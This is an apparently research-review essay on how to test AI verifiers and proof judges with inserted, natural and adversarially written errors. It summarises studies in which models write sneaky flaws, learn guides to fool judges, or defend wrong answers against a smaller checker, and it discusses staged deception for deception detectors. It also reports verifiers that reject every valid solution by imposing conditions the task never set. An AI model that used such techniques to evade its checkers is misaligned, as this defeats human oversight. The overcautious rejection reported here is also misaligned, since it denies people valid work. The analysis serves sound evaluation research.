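Reweighting assumes that inserted and natural errors of the same type are equally hard to catch. Dividing by x without handling x = 0 omits a case, and so does leaving out one of twelve configurations in a long geometric argument, but a verifier may catch nearly every omission of the first kind and almost none of the second.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) suggests that inserted and natural errors can differ in difficulty even when they look the same. The experiment was about training rather than testing. Wu and colleagues tried to teach three small language models to correct their own mistakes by training them on worked solutions to problems such as four-digit multiplications. A fifth of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors, such as a wrong carry, each followed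 by the phrase "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step.

The inserted errors matched natural ones unusually well. Wu and colleagues trained versions of the models on correct solutions only and collected 100 multiplications that these versions got wrong. They then generated 10,000 inserted errors at the step with the first mistake, and these included the model's exact mistake in 95% to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

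Nevertheless, training on inserted errors had little effect on multiplication, where accuracy rose by less than 5 points. The trained version of gemma-3 recognised 83% of new inserted errors but only 20% of the natural ones made by its counterpart. For Qwen2.5, recognition fell from 100% on inserted errors to 78% on natural ones, and the share of errors it went on to correct fell from 99% to 40%. When Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same mistake a quarter of the time.

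Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's own errors depend on context in a way that the inserted ones did not. One likely reason is that they inserted errors at random steps, many of which the model could do correctly, while natural errors occur at steps that are difficult for it. A model that gets an addition wrong is ill-equipped to detect the mistake. The drop might be smaller if the verifier is better at the task than the model that wrote the solution, or has different weaknesses.

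Testers should therefore insert realistic errors in realistic places. They can have the generator solve the same problem several times, then insert errors at steps where its attempts disagree. This would still miss steps that the generator gets wrong in the same way every time.

### Traces of the insertion

An inserted error may also be easier to catch because inserting it left something odd in the text. When Wu and colleagues tried prompting language models to write the errors, the mistakes often looked unnatural or came with a statement that they were mistakes.

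Inserting errors by rule can also leave traces in the text. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, developed a method that labels each step of a chain of reasoning as true or false. To test it on logic puzzles about invented creatures and on commonsense questions, they negated each statement with a probability of one half. Some of the negated statements were ungrammatical, such as "not Brimpuses are grimpuses", and others began with "Not true:" or "Incorrect:".

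The paper prints three corrupted answers to commonsense questions, with 15 steps in total, 12 of them wrong. A crude rule that flags any step containing the word "not" or beginning with "False" or "Incorrect" catches all 12 wrong steps and wrongly flags one of the three sound ones. It therefore labels 14 of the 15 steps correctly, as many as Kim and colleagues' method does.

Three examples are too few to show that their method relied on the wording, and the method works quite differently, by searching for labels that make the known correct answer more probable. Language models prompted to label the steps directly got only about 50% to 70% right on the full commonsense set, so they apparently weren't exploiting the negations. But a word search can nearly pass this test, so passing it is poor evidence that a verifier understands the reasoning.

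The errors inserted into the arithmetic problems leave a different trace, because Kim and colleagues changed numbers without carrying the changes through. In one corrupted solution, 10 eggs remain after the baking, but the next step has 9 left to sell. A verifier could detect this contradiction without checking the arithmetic. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method's performance may depend on the distribution of errors, but they report encouraging preliminary results on natural errors and call for broader tests.

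Testers can look for traces of the insertion by training a simple classifier on word counts to distinguish altered cases from their matched controls. If the classifier beats chance on pairs it hasn't seen, the insertion has probably left a pattern in the wording. Testers can also show a judge the solutions without the problem. If the judge can still pick out the altered ones, it may be detecting such traces, or it may have found a real contradiction within a solution, which is visible without the problem too.

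### Errors made by students and by models

Natural errors from one source may also be a poor guide to natural errors from another. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, had four language models grade 224 exam answers by high-school students and 224 answers by language models to the same 14 problems. Experts marked both sets using a scoring guide. The table gives the share of answers for which each judge's score was at least two points away from the expert's:

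| Judge | Answers by models | Answers by students |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

Mao and colleagues prompted each model to act as a high-school student and solve the problem, without asking for any mistakes. They call the models' answers "synthetic", but the errors in them are natural, like those in the students' answers, so the study doesn't test inserted errors. It is still a warning to anyone who plans to have a model write errors, because if the mistakes models make while trying to be right are a poor guide to how judges handle students' mistakes, the mistakes models make on request may well be too.

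Every judge did worse on the students' answers, so accuracy on one source of natural errors did not carry over to the other. But the judges rank in almost the same order in both columns, and the two that swap places on the students' answers are only 2.4 points apart, which could easily be chance with 224 answers.

The study measures scoring rather than detection, and a model can detect a mistake yet give a score far from the expert's. In one case, Gemini identified a student's algebra mistake but still gave 11 points out of 14 because it judged the later steps reasonable, while the expert gave 2. Mao and colleagues reviewed 64 of Gemini's large disagreements with the experts and attributed 26 to differences over how severely to penalize a mistake. A verifier that only had to accept or reject solutions might have got some of those 26 right.

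Software had to transcribe the students' handwritten answers, but untidy presentation explains little of the gap. Mao and colleagues took 72 student answers that Gemini had scored inaccurately and had a model rewrite them in textbook style without changing the mathematics. Gemini's score was still at least two points off for 89% of them. Disagreement among human graders doesn't explain the gap either, since a second expert marked 50 of the students' answers and always differed from the first by less than two points.

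Mao and colleagues think that the models' errors are more uniform than the students'. They converted each faulty passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and found that a model's error was, on average, 0.65 times as far from its nearest neighbour as a student's was. Part of the difference probably arises because only seven models wrote all the synthetic answers, often with several attempts at the same problem. When Mao and colleagues left out the Qwen models, the ratio rose to 0.85. A tester who uses a single model to write errors should expect even less variety.

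### The argument about staged deception

Researchers who want to detect deception by AI systems have a similar shortage of natural examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve some outcome. Since nobody has a good supply of confirmed cases, researchers stage them. Smith and colleagues argue that the staged cases may not be deception of this kind at all, for three reasons:

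- The behaviour may be a learned response. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice need not be trying to make Alice believe anything.
- The model may be playing a role. When a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asked about a breach that the agent had reason to hide, its reply included descriptions of its own posture and expression, as in a story.
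- The prompt may change what the model believes. When told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini usually maintained this under questioning. Smith and colleagues think it is better described as mistaken than as lying.

They argue that nobody can currently test whether a detector developed on staged cases works on real ones, not that it will fail. They say developers need evidence that it works before taking costly steps, such as halting a deployment, based on the detector's output.

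Most of the labelling problem disappears for reasoning, because whether a step supports its conclusion doesn't depend on what its author believed or intended. For example, the odd-number proof is unsound whether a student made the mistake or a tester inserted it.

But intention could matter if the verifier examines the internal activity of the model that wrote the reasoning, as some proposed deception detectors do. A model told to write a flawed proof may represent the flaw as deliberate, while one that makes an unintentional mistake presumably represents the step as correct. A verifier developed on deliberate flaws might learn to detect the instruction to make a mistake, and would then miss unintentional ones.

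The objection about testing applies to any verifier, because tests on inserted errors alone cannot show that their results carry over to natural ones. But people who test reasoning verifiers have an advantage over deception researchers, because some kinds of reasoning contain many confirmed natural errors.

### Measuring the transfer directly

A direct test of the assumption runs the same verifiers on both kinds of error in a domain where natural ones are common:

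1. Choose solutions in which experts have already found many natural errors, such as the competition problems in ProcessBench.
2. Insert errors into sound solutions to the same problems by the same generators, using the method planned for the data of interest.
3. Have experts sort both sets of errors into types without knowing which are inserted.
4. Run several verifiers on both sets and on sound controls. Experts can make a matched control for a natural error by repairing it.
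5. Compare the detection rates within each type, the overall rates, and the order of the verifiers.

FindTheFlaws contains both natural errors and deliberately written ones, but they come from different subjects, so a difference in verifier performance between its datasets could be due to the subject.

Sorting errors by type can separate the causes of a gap. Suppose the verifier that catches 78% of inserted errors catches 40% of natural ones. Reweighting the inserted results to the natural mix gives 45.5%, so the difference in mix accounts for 32.5 of the 38 points. The remaining 5.5 points could come from differences in difficulty, from traces, or from chance. With 200 inserted and 200 natural errors, the standard error of the overall gap would be about 4.5 points.

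Testers who compare how verifiers rank on inserted and natural errors need to allow for strictness. A verifier that rejects more of everything will catch more errors of both kinds, just as a test suite that runs more code catches more mutants and more real faults. Detection rates on the two sets could therefore be correlated even if no verifier could tell sound reasoning from flawed. Testers can avoid this by setting every verifier's threshold to give the same false-rejection rate, or by comparing values of Youden's J. They also need enough verifiers to make a chance match unlikely. Three verifiers would fall into the same order on both sets by luck one time in six, and five only one time in 120. Verifiers built on the same language model tend to make similar mistakes, so each adds less evidence than an independent one would.

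The result may not carry over to the data of interest. Natural errors are common when problems are hard for the solver, and the gap between detection rates on inserted and natural errors may be different where errors are rare. Repeating the test with several generators and kinds of problem is safer. If the detection rate is 5 to 30 percentage points lower on natural errors across those tests, a verifier that catches 90% of inserted errors in the data of interest might catch 60% to 85% of the natural ones. Even that range may be optimistic, because the tests include only natural errors that an expert managed to find.

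## Testing with flaws designed to deceive the verifier

In an adversarial test, the tester looks for errors that the verifier accepts, using each verdict to choose the next error to try. This shows whether someone can find errors that the verifier misses, and how much effort that takes. Ordinary insertion, where the tester chooses the errors before running the verifier, instead estimates how often the verifier misses errors of a certain kind.

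### The adversarial loop

1. A writer, usually a language model, alters a sound argument to introduce a flaw.
2. A checker who knows what the writer changed confirms that the flaw is real.
3. The verifier reviews the altered argument without seeing the original or any description of the change.
4. A second checker compares the verifier's report with the flaw and decides whether the verifier named it.
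5. The writer reads the results and tries again.

In the proof about two odd numbers, a writer might first change the sum to 2(j + k) + 1, which the verifier catches by redoing the algebra. After reading the verifier's report, the writer leaves the algebra correct but uses the letter k for both numbers. If the verifier accepts that version, the writer has found a weakness and can try the same flaw in other proofs.

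The second step matters even more here than in ordinary insertion, because searching for alterations that the verifier accepts also turns up harmless ones. Suppose 3% of the alterations that pass the check are harmless, and the verifier misses 10% of the real flaws. Out of 1,000 alterations, it would accept 97 real flaws and nearly all of the 30 harmless changes, so about 24% of its apparent misses would be correct acceptances. A writer who learned from those results would tend to make more harmless changes.

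### An adversarial test of two proof judges

Shabadi, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Strategies To Break Judges*, ran this loop with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In the main experiments, each model did every job, including writing the flaws, checking them and judging the altered proofs. The proofs came from four collections:

| Collection | Size | Evidence that the originals were sound |
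|---|---|---|
| Competition solutions | 40 | Marked correct in the source data |
| Graduate course notes | 20 extracts | Official MIT teaching material |
| OpenAI manuscripts | 10 chapters of new results | OpenAI reports a Lean proof of each argument |
| Research papers | 10 papers from 2023 to 2026 | Journal publication or the authors' records |

The competition solutions were short, and the other texts averaged about 10,000 words. A language model wrote the competition solutions, and their "correct" labels may not have come from human experts.

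Half of the proofs in each collection were for discovery. The writer made 25 attempts on each of these proofs, with feedback after every attempt. Another agent then condensed all the attempts into a guide to what had and had not fooled the judge.

Shabadi and colleagues tested the guide on the other half of the proofs, using two writers that were identical except that only one had the guide. Neither received feedback, and together they made ten attempts per proof. Three judges independently reviewed each flaw that passed the validity check. The judges had no time limit and had to list every error they found, however minor. A review counted as a miss if it did not name the planted flaw.

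Flaws written with the guide were 1.5 times as likely to escape GPT-5.6 Sol as flaws written without it, and 3.5 times as likely to escape Claude Opus 5. The guide clearly raised Opus's miss rate on all four collections. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's miss rate substantially on the OpenAI manuscripts and somewhat on the research papers, but made little difference on the competition solutions and course notes.

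The study also counts missed reviews by area of mathematics. Adding these up gives approximate miss rates for each collection, with both writers' flaws combined:

| Collection | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition solutions | Very low | 5–6% |
| Graduate course notes | 12% | 19–26% |
| OpenAI manuscripts | 18% or more | 16–21% |
| Research papers | 27–33% | 27–29% |

The ranges allow for areas with no published count and for reviews that did not finish. If the 1.5-fold and 3.5-fold increases describe all four collections together, the guide raised the miss rate from roughly 8% to roughly 12% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from roughly 6% to roughly 21% for Opus.

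Shabadi and colleagues calculate 95% intervals for these rates as if every review were independent, and acknowledge that they don't adjust for clustering. On the research papers, Opus missed 41 of 150 planned reviews, which gives an interval of about 21% to 35%. But those reviews covered only five papers, with 30 reviews each, and the misses per paper were 15, 14, 7, 3 and 2. Treating the five papers as the sample widens the interval to about 2% to 52%. Clustering affects the comparison between the two writers less because both worked on the same papers.

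The writers also repeated errors. The 392 valid flaws by GPT-5.6 Sol contained only 270 distinct errors. Most changes were tiny, with a median of 14 characters for flaws that fooled at least one judge and 13 for those that fooled none.

### More effort and a different judge

Letting the judge think for longer fixed only some of these misses. For each model, Shabadi and colleagues took 12 guided flaws that the original judges had missed, all from the OpenAI manuscripts and research papers. They gave each flaw to a new judge running the same model at a much higher reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Sol still missed about half, including all of the flaws that had been most successful before. Opus missed all of its own, though two of its runs ended without a result.

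These flaws were among the hardest the search had produced, so the results don't show how much extra reasoning helps with flaws in general. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement may also have been luck, because judges at the original setting sometimes disagreed about the same flaw.

Using a judge from another company helped more. Shabadi and colleagues selected the ten guided flaws in each collection that had fooled a model most often, then gave them to the other model. Opus missed 10 of the 40 flaws written by GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed 22 of the 40 written by Opus. These figures don't compare the models fairly, because each judged different flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol had produced so few successful flaws in the competition solutions that eight of the ten selected had never fooled a judge. Opus also spent longer on long proofs, averaging 13 minutes per OpenAI manuscript compared with 5.5 for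 GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How far to trust the labels

The study's results depend on language models to check whether each flaw is real and whether the judge named it. Shabadi and colleagues consider the first check easy, because the checker is given both versions and an explanation of the change. They manually inspected ten of its outputs for each model. Even if all ten were right, the checker's error rate for that model could be as high as 26%. They also acknowledge that the checkers may have the same blind spots as the judges. If so, the writer could fool both with the same harmless change, and the study would record a miss.

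A judge that missed the planted flaw might still have rejected the proof for another reason. On the altered course notes, GPT-5.6 Sol reported an average of 17 other errors per review. Nobody checked whether these were real. A system that rejected any text with a reported error would have rejected most of the altered notes, including many where the judge missed the planted flaw, but it would probably have rejected many of the originals too. On the OpenAI manuscripts, the model reported only one other error in every five reviews. Most of the reviews that missed the planted flaw reported no errors, so the same system would have accepted those flawed proofs.

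Shabadi and colleagues did not use what they had learned to improve the judges, so it remains unknown whether a judge warned about these weaknesses would do better on new proofs.

### Training a writer and a verifier against each other

Developers can also train the verifier on the flaws that fooled it, then train the writer to fool the improved verifier. In a prover–verifier game, the writer is called the prover. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a large prover and a much smaller verifier on grade-school maths problems with known answers. For each problem, they randomly assigned the prover to try to convince the verifier of either a correct solution (the "helpful" role) or an incorrect one (the "sneaky" role).

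Each round begins with training a fresh verifier on solutions from the original prover and those of earlier rounds, half of them correct. Then the prover trains by reinforcement learning against that verifier. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The most effective reward for the prover was:

- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky)
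- −V′, if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative

An unconvincing solution gets the same penalty whether or not its answer suits the prover's role, helpful or sneaky, so the prover has to be convincing first. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put suiting the role ahead of being convincing, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Inserted errors cause the same problem when they leave traces in the wording.

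To measure how robust the verifiers were, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against them and counted the training steps needed to succeed. Under the reward Kirchner and colleagues had used in their own training, a prover succeeded if at least 95% of its solutions were wrong and these scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. When the verifier's initial training used a hundredth as much computing power as the prover's, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round. When it used a thousandth as much, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues call their tests "far from complete" and see no simple way to check a verifier against every possible sneaky prover.

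The game also produces useful test material. Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones tended to have a single flaw in otherwise sound work, such as translating the words into the wrong equation. People under a time limit became worse at judging these solutions as the rounds went on, though the study that measured this had design flaws.

The helpful prover wrote clearer solutions but was less accurate than a prover trained only to get the right answer, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid this tax by first training a solver for accuracy alone, then freezing it and training a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that the verifier can check. A faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator argues for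 a wrong answer and is given the correct one so that it can avoid it. If the solver's answer is wrong, the faithful translator loses reward for making it convincing.

The faithful translator's solutions were 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the solver and 22.3% for a prover trained in the original way. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests the verifier had improved. However, the models were small and old, the game ran for only two rounds, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also suggest the original kind of prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

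In both games, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct. No one has to check each flaw independently, but the verifier never learns to reject bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. It would learn to accept the student's odd-number proof, and a helpful prover could earn a reward for writing it.

### Self-play critics

Testing verifiers that assess individual steps requires errors within those steps. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model against each other. One copy, the sneaky generator, rewrites a correct step to contain an error. The other, the critic, judges whether the step is correct. If the critic catches the error, it gains a point and the generator loses one; if it misses, the scoring is reversed.

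To check that an error is real, the model that wrote the original solution tries to complete it several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step is used in the game only if the original leads to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never does. This check requires no human labels, and it doesn't rely on a judge that might miss the same errors as the critic. But it excludes flaws that don't change the final answer, and it could accept a sound step from which the model fails to reach the right answer.

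The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. On PRM800K, another collection of solutions with human labels for each step, it rose from 71.0% to 75.8%. Both collections contain natural errors, so practice on deliberately deceptive errors improved the critic's performance on natural ones, at least for these problems. The early generator was too weak for the critic to learn much from playing against it, so in the second round Chen and colleagues set the improved generator against the older critic, which made the game more even.

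A verifier could also learn to reject everything. Chen and colleagues guard against this by including correct steps in the critic's training. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) trains a prover to resist false criticism. If the prover's solution is wrong, a helpful critic points out the error. If the solution is right, a misleading critic invents an error. The prover isn't told which critic it is facing and has to decide whether to change its answer. Testers could use such invented criticisms to see whether they lead a verifier to reject correct solutions.

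Like any repaired verifier, one trained in these games needs a fresh test, in this case with a writer it has not trained against.

### Defending wrong answers in conversation

A writer can also try to deceive a verifier that asks questions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, tested this on 198 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that was not told about the deception, could challenge the argument for up to 12 rounds before accepting or rejecting it.

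Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). In a second version, Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep its defence convincing. Haiku then accepted 18 (9.1%), a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.307). Four runs across the two versions ended because Sonnet's responses were in the wrong format, and Zhang and colleagues counted these as rejections.

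They tried only two ways of deceiving Haiku, so they do not treat 9.1% as an upper limit on how often it can be fooled. A different set of instructions, or a writer that learned from its failures, might fool Haiku more often.

Haiku may well have been worse at catching Sonnet's ordinary mistakes than its deliberate deceptions, so the figure isn't an upper limit on how often Haiku misses ordinary mistakes. When Sonnet tried to answer the same questions correctly, it gave 47 wrong initial answers, and Haiku accepted seven of them (14.9%) without change. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 28%. One likely reason for a higher rate is that ordinary mistakes were concentrated on hard questions, which were probably hard for Haiku too, while the deceptive answers covered every question. On a harder set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's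 wrong initial answers and only 25.0% of its right ones.

### What a search measures

The chance of fooling a verifier grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently escapes with probability r, the probability that at least one of k attempts escapes is

1 − (1 − r)^k

If r is 5%, the probability that at least one attempt gets past the verifier is 23% for five attempts, 72% for 25 and 95% for 60. A verifier that a writer broke on 72% of proofs might therefore still catch 95% of that writer's flaws. Neither number is the natural miss rate, because both depend on the flaws the writer chooses to write.

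Attempts on the same proof are rarely independent. Suppose the verifier can't be fooled on half the proofs, and each attempt on the other half escapes detection 10% of the time. The average escape rate is still 5%, but the share of proofs on which at least one of 25 attempts succeeds falls to 46%. A writer who learns from feedback, however, may become more successful with each attempt. Testers should therefore report the number of attempts per proof, whether the writer received feedback, the escape rate per attempt, and the share of proofs on which the writer succeeded.

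Reviewing each argument several times helps only if the misses are random. If each of three reviews independently missed 5% of flaws, all three would miss only about one flaw in 8,000. But some of the flaws that Shabadi and colleagues found got past all three judges, and did so again at a higher reasoning setting, so repeating the review adds little protection against such flaws.

### When the worst case matters

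The results of searching for flaws that deceive a verifier are relevant when the verifier's ordinary use involves something like a search. The clearest example is a person or model repeatedly trying to get a false claim accepted, but this can also happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a model samples 25 solutions to a problem that is too hard for it, all of them flawed, and a developer keeps any that the verifier accepts. If the verifier has an independent 5% chance of missing the flaw in each solution, there is a 72% chance that it accepts at least one.

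Reinforcement learning can go much further, because it makes accepted solutions more common and then samples again. One of the attacks in the study by Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for a high score from the verifier, without telling it to be wrong. They counted the attack as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, which happened against the smaller verifiers in the early rounds. A developer who uses a verifier as a training reward should therefore care about the worst flaws that training could find, as well as the verifier's miss rate on the model's current mistakes.

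For a verifier that checks textbook derivations or exam answers once each, the natural miss rate is more useful than the adversarial one, because the writers don't know what the verifier will accept and can't try again. An adversarial test may still help a developer find weaknesses to fix, but it would be a mistake to reject a useful verifier because a determined writer eventually fooled it.

### Why a failed search proves little

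One confirmed escape proves that the verifier has a weakness, but a search that finds no escapes is only weak evidence that the verifier has no weakness. If a writer fails in 60 independent attempts, the escape rate could still be as high as 4.9% by the exact bound. At that rate, someone with 25 attempts would have about a 71% chance of at least one escape. To be confident that someone with 1,000 attempts has at most a 5% chance, a tester would need to show that the escape rate is below about 0.005%, which takes roughly 58,000 attempts without an escape by the rule of three.

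Even then, the result would apply only to the writer used in the test. In the study by Shabadi and colleagues, the same model wrote flaws with and without a short guide, and the guide made its flaws 3.5 times as likely to fool Opus. A tester who had used only the unguided writer would have badly underestimated how often flaws could fool the verifier.

Only the design of a check can guarantee that it works against every writer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Freivalds' test, which checks a claimed product C of two matrices A and B without multiplying them. The verifier picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, however the writer chose C, because the writer can't predict r. A wrong product therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five tests if the verifier makes no mistakes. Most arguments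 in prose have no known test of this kind, so a search for flaws that deceive a verifier can show that it is weak but can't put a limit on how weak it is.

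## What happens when an untested verifier is allowed to reject work

An untested verifier can do harm by rejecting sound work as well as by accepting flawed work. A false rejection does little harm if an expert reads the work anyway, but many automated systems discard whatever the verifier rejects.

### Filters, searches and error reports

The sound work that a verifier rejects is rarely a random sample. The best judges in *SLMJury* sometimes rejected correct competition solutions that used uncommon notation or non-standard derivations, so an original proof is probably at more risk than a routine one. Correct answers to hard problems are rejected most often. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

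False rejections compound in a search. Suppose a program builds a proof from ten lemmas and abandons the approach if the verifier rejects any of them. If the verifier has an independent 10% chance of rejecting each sound lemma, the program will complete only about 35% of sound approaches (0.9^10). When it abandons a sound approach, it will move on to others that may be worse.

A researcher who uses a verifier's rejection rate to measure a model's error rate will also count the verifier's mistakes. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) examines a system that either certifies an argument or declines to. In a trial on 100 problems, 12 runs ended in execution errors. Of the other 88, 60 ended because the system had not produced a valid formal version of the argument, and in 52 of those no judge assessed it. In 90 attempts at problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition,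 the system certified 19 arguments, declined two and failed with an execution error on 69. Treating all 71 uncertified attempts as flawed arguments would give an error rate of 79%.

The system's judges listed 4,547 problems in 1,878 rejections, and 44.4% of these problems were hidden premises. The paper does not validate these counts independently, so they may partly reflect what the judges tend to object to.

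### Verifiers that reject every solution

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can write their own verifiers. For each of 222 tasks, such as handling a bank customer's request or fixing a bug, a model wrote a program to accept or reject any attempt at the task. Yin and colleagues then ran the programs on a total of 4,993 hidden test cases, 1,566 of which were valid solutions. The programs checked actions and code rather than arguments.

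All 19 models wrote verifiers that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions and failed to accept 29.8% to 78.9% of valid ones. Some of these failures were crashes or missing verdicts, but for every model more than half were outright rejections.

Most of the false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every test case for their task. For each of nine models, such verifiers produced 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections. In a separate batch written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of the 222 verifiers rejected everything, depending on the settings, and they produced 93.3% to 95.5% of the false rejections. With every task weighted equally, the remaining verifiers wrongly rejected only about 2% to 4% of valid solutions. Hardly any individual verifier therefore had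 a false-rejection rate near the average of about one-third.

A verifier that rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only flawed cases. The verifiers written by GPT-5.6 Sol came close to rejecting everything on tasks that involved changing the state of a simulated environment. They accepted none of the solutions designed to cheat and only 23.0% of the valid ones.

Yin and colleagues traced some of these failures to conditions the task never imposed. In one banking task, the verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because they used a harmless query for looking up a customer's past disputes, which was missing from its list of permitted tools. Another verifier had to identify three office items in a customer's order, but its list of keywords didn't include headphones, so it found only two.

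The models had tested their verifiers before submitting them. Yin and colleagues examined 16 faulty verifiers and found that, for eight of them, the model had never managed to get a valid solution accepted. The other eight had passed their tests, but only on solutions that happened to meet the unjustified condition. For example, two verifiers for a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, forbade changes to a folder that a valid repair could alter. The models had tested them on changes to other files, and each verifier went on to reject all four valid repairs. (Yin and colleagues chose the 16 to explain known failures, so the even split says nothing about how common each cause is.)

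They recommend confirming that a verifier accepts a correct solution, then varying whatever the task leaves open. They did not test this advice, but a single correct solution can expose a verifier that rejects everything, as long as the solution doesn't share the verifier's mistaken assumptions. For the claim that the sum of two odd numbers is even, a tester could add a proof that uses remainders. Each odd number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, so their sum leaves the same remainder as 1 + 1, which is 0. A verifier that accepts the algebraic proof but rejects this one requires a particular method.

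### When an error counts as a rejection

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system that searched for a proof of an open problem in coding theory. Two people exchange bits so that one can learn the other's message, while an adversary erases some of the bits. The problem is to find the largest fraction of the bits that can be erased with the message still getting through. Earlier work had shown that the answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3.

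The system sent each claimed solution to three verifiers: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It accepted a proof only if all three approved. If a verifier returned no readable verdict, the system counted that as not approving.

Each rule is cautious on its own, but together they made approval impossible in most cases. Twelve attempts reached the verifiers over three runs. In ten of them, Claude's review contained no mathematical judgment, because the system could not read a verdict from its response in eight cases and the request failed in the other two. No proof could have passed in those ten cases. The runs finished normally, and the stored votes looked the same as three genuine rejections, so nothing alerted the operators.

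There is no evidence that the system rejected a sound proof. Gemini approved three attempts that gave the answer as 2/3, but GPT rejected all three, and no expert settled the disagreement. Another attempt gave 3/5, which Xu and colleagues call incorrect. A system that relied only on Gemini would have reported a solution three times, so requiring agreement was probably wise. However, any correct proof would also have failed in ten of the twelve cases.

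The system also extracted lemmas from both proofs and reviews and kept them in a library for later attempts. Of the 93 lemmas it added, 24 came from reviews of rejected attempts. One was that balancing two quantities gives p = 4/9, not 5/8. The reviewer was correcting the algebra in a rejected proof, but in the library the correction looked like an established fact about the problem. Another was that p = 3/7 follows from p = 1/2 − p/6. The algebra is right, but the equation may hold only under the assumptions of the argument that the reviewer was refuting.

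Later attempts encountered these lemmas. Of the library's 1,469 answers to queries, 174 (11.8%) cited at least one lemma taken from a review. Xu and colleagues did not test whether this led to worse proofs. The other 69 lemmas came from proof attempts that had not passed verification either, but they had not been taken out of the context of a refutation.

Xu and colleagues suggest recording a missing verdict separately from a rejection and alerting the operator to it. Tests of a verifier should also give no credit for an unreadable reply. Shah and colleagues counted such a reply as a miss if the answer was faulty and as a false alarm if it was correct, so a verifier could not improve its score by returning one.

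### The cost of unanimity

Even when every verifier works, requiring unanimous approval can discard a lot of sound work. If k independent verifiers each reject a share F of sound proofs, the share that all of them accept is

(1 − F)^k

If five verifiers each independently reject 10% of sound proofs, they will unanimously accept 0.9^5, or 59%, of those proofs. If one of the five always rejects, the share falls to zero, however good the other four are. To accept 95% of sound proofs unanimously, each of the five would need a false-rejection rate of about 1%.

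A majority vote is much less sensitive to one bad verifier, but it lets more flaws through. Suppose each verifier also misses 30% of flaws:

| Rule for five verifiers | Sound proofs accepted | Sound proofs accepted if one verifier always rejects | Flawed proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must approve | 59% | 0% | 0.2% |
| At least three must approve | 99% | 95% | 16% |

The last column assumes all five are working normally. Real verifiers tend to make the same mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. Requiring unanimous approval would then discard fewer sound proofs than the table shows, but also accept more flawed ones.

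### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A verifier can reject a flawed solution for an error the solution doesn't contain. Liu and colleagues measured how often this happened when GPT-4o-mini checked its own answers to 198 science questions from GPQA and 200 AIME problems. They used a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, to assess whether each rejection named the actual error.

On GPQA, GPT-4o-mini rejected 75 of its own wrong solutions but named the error in only 19 of them (25%). On AIME, it named the error in 30 of the 117 wrong solutions it rejected (26%). GPT-5-mini judged the explanations and may have misjudged some. GPT-4o-mini is also an old model, so newer verifiers may do better.

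The paper's table of results counts wrong-reason rejections and rejections of correct solutions together as "false positives", but its other figures make it possible to separate them:

| | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions rejected | 75 of 129 (58%) | 117 of 173 (68%) |
| Wrong solutions rejected for the actual error | 19 of 129 (15%) | 30 of 173 (17%) |
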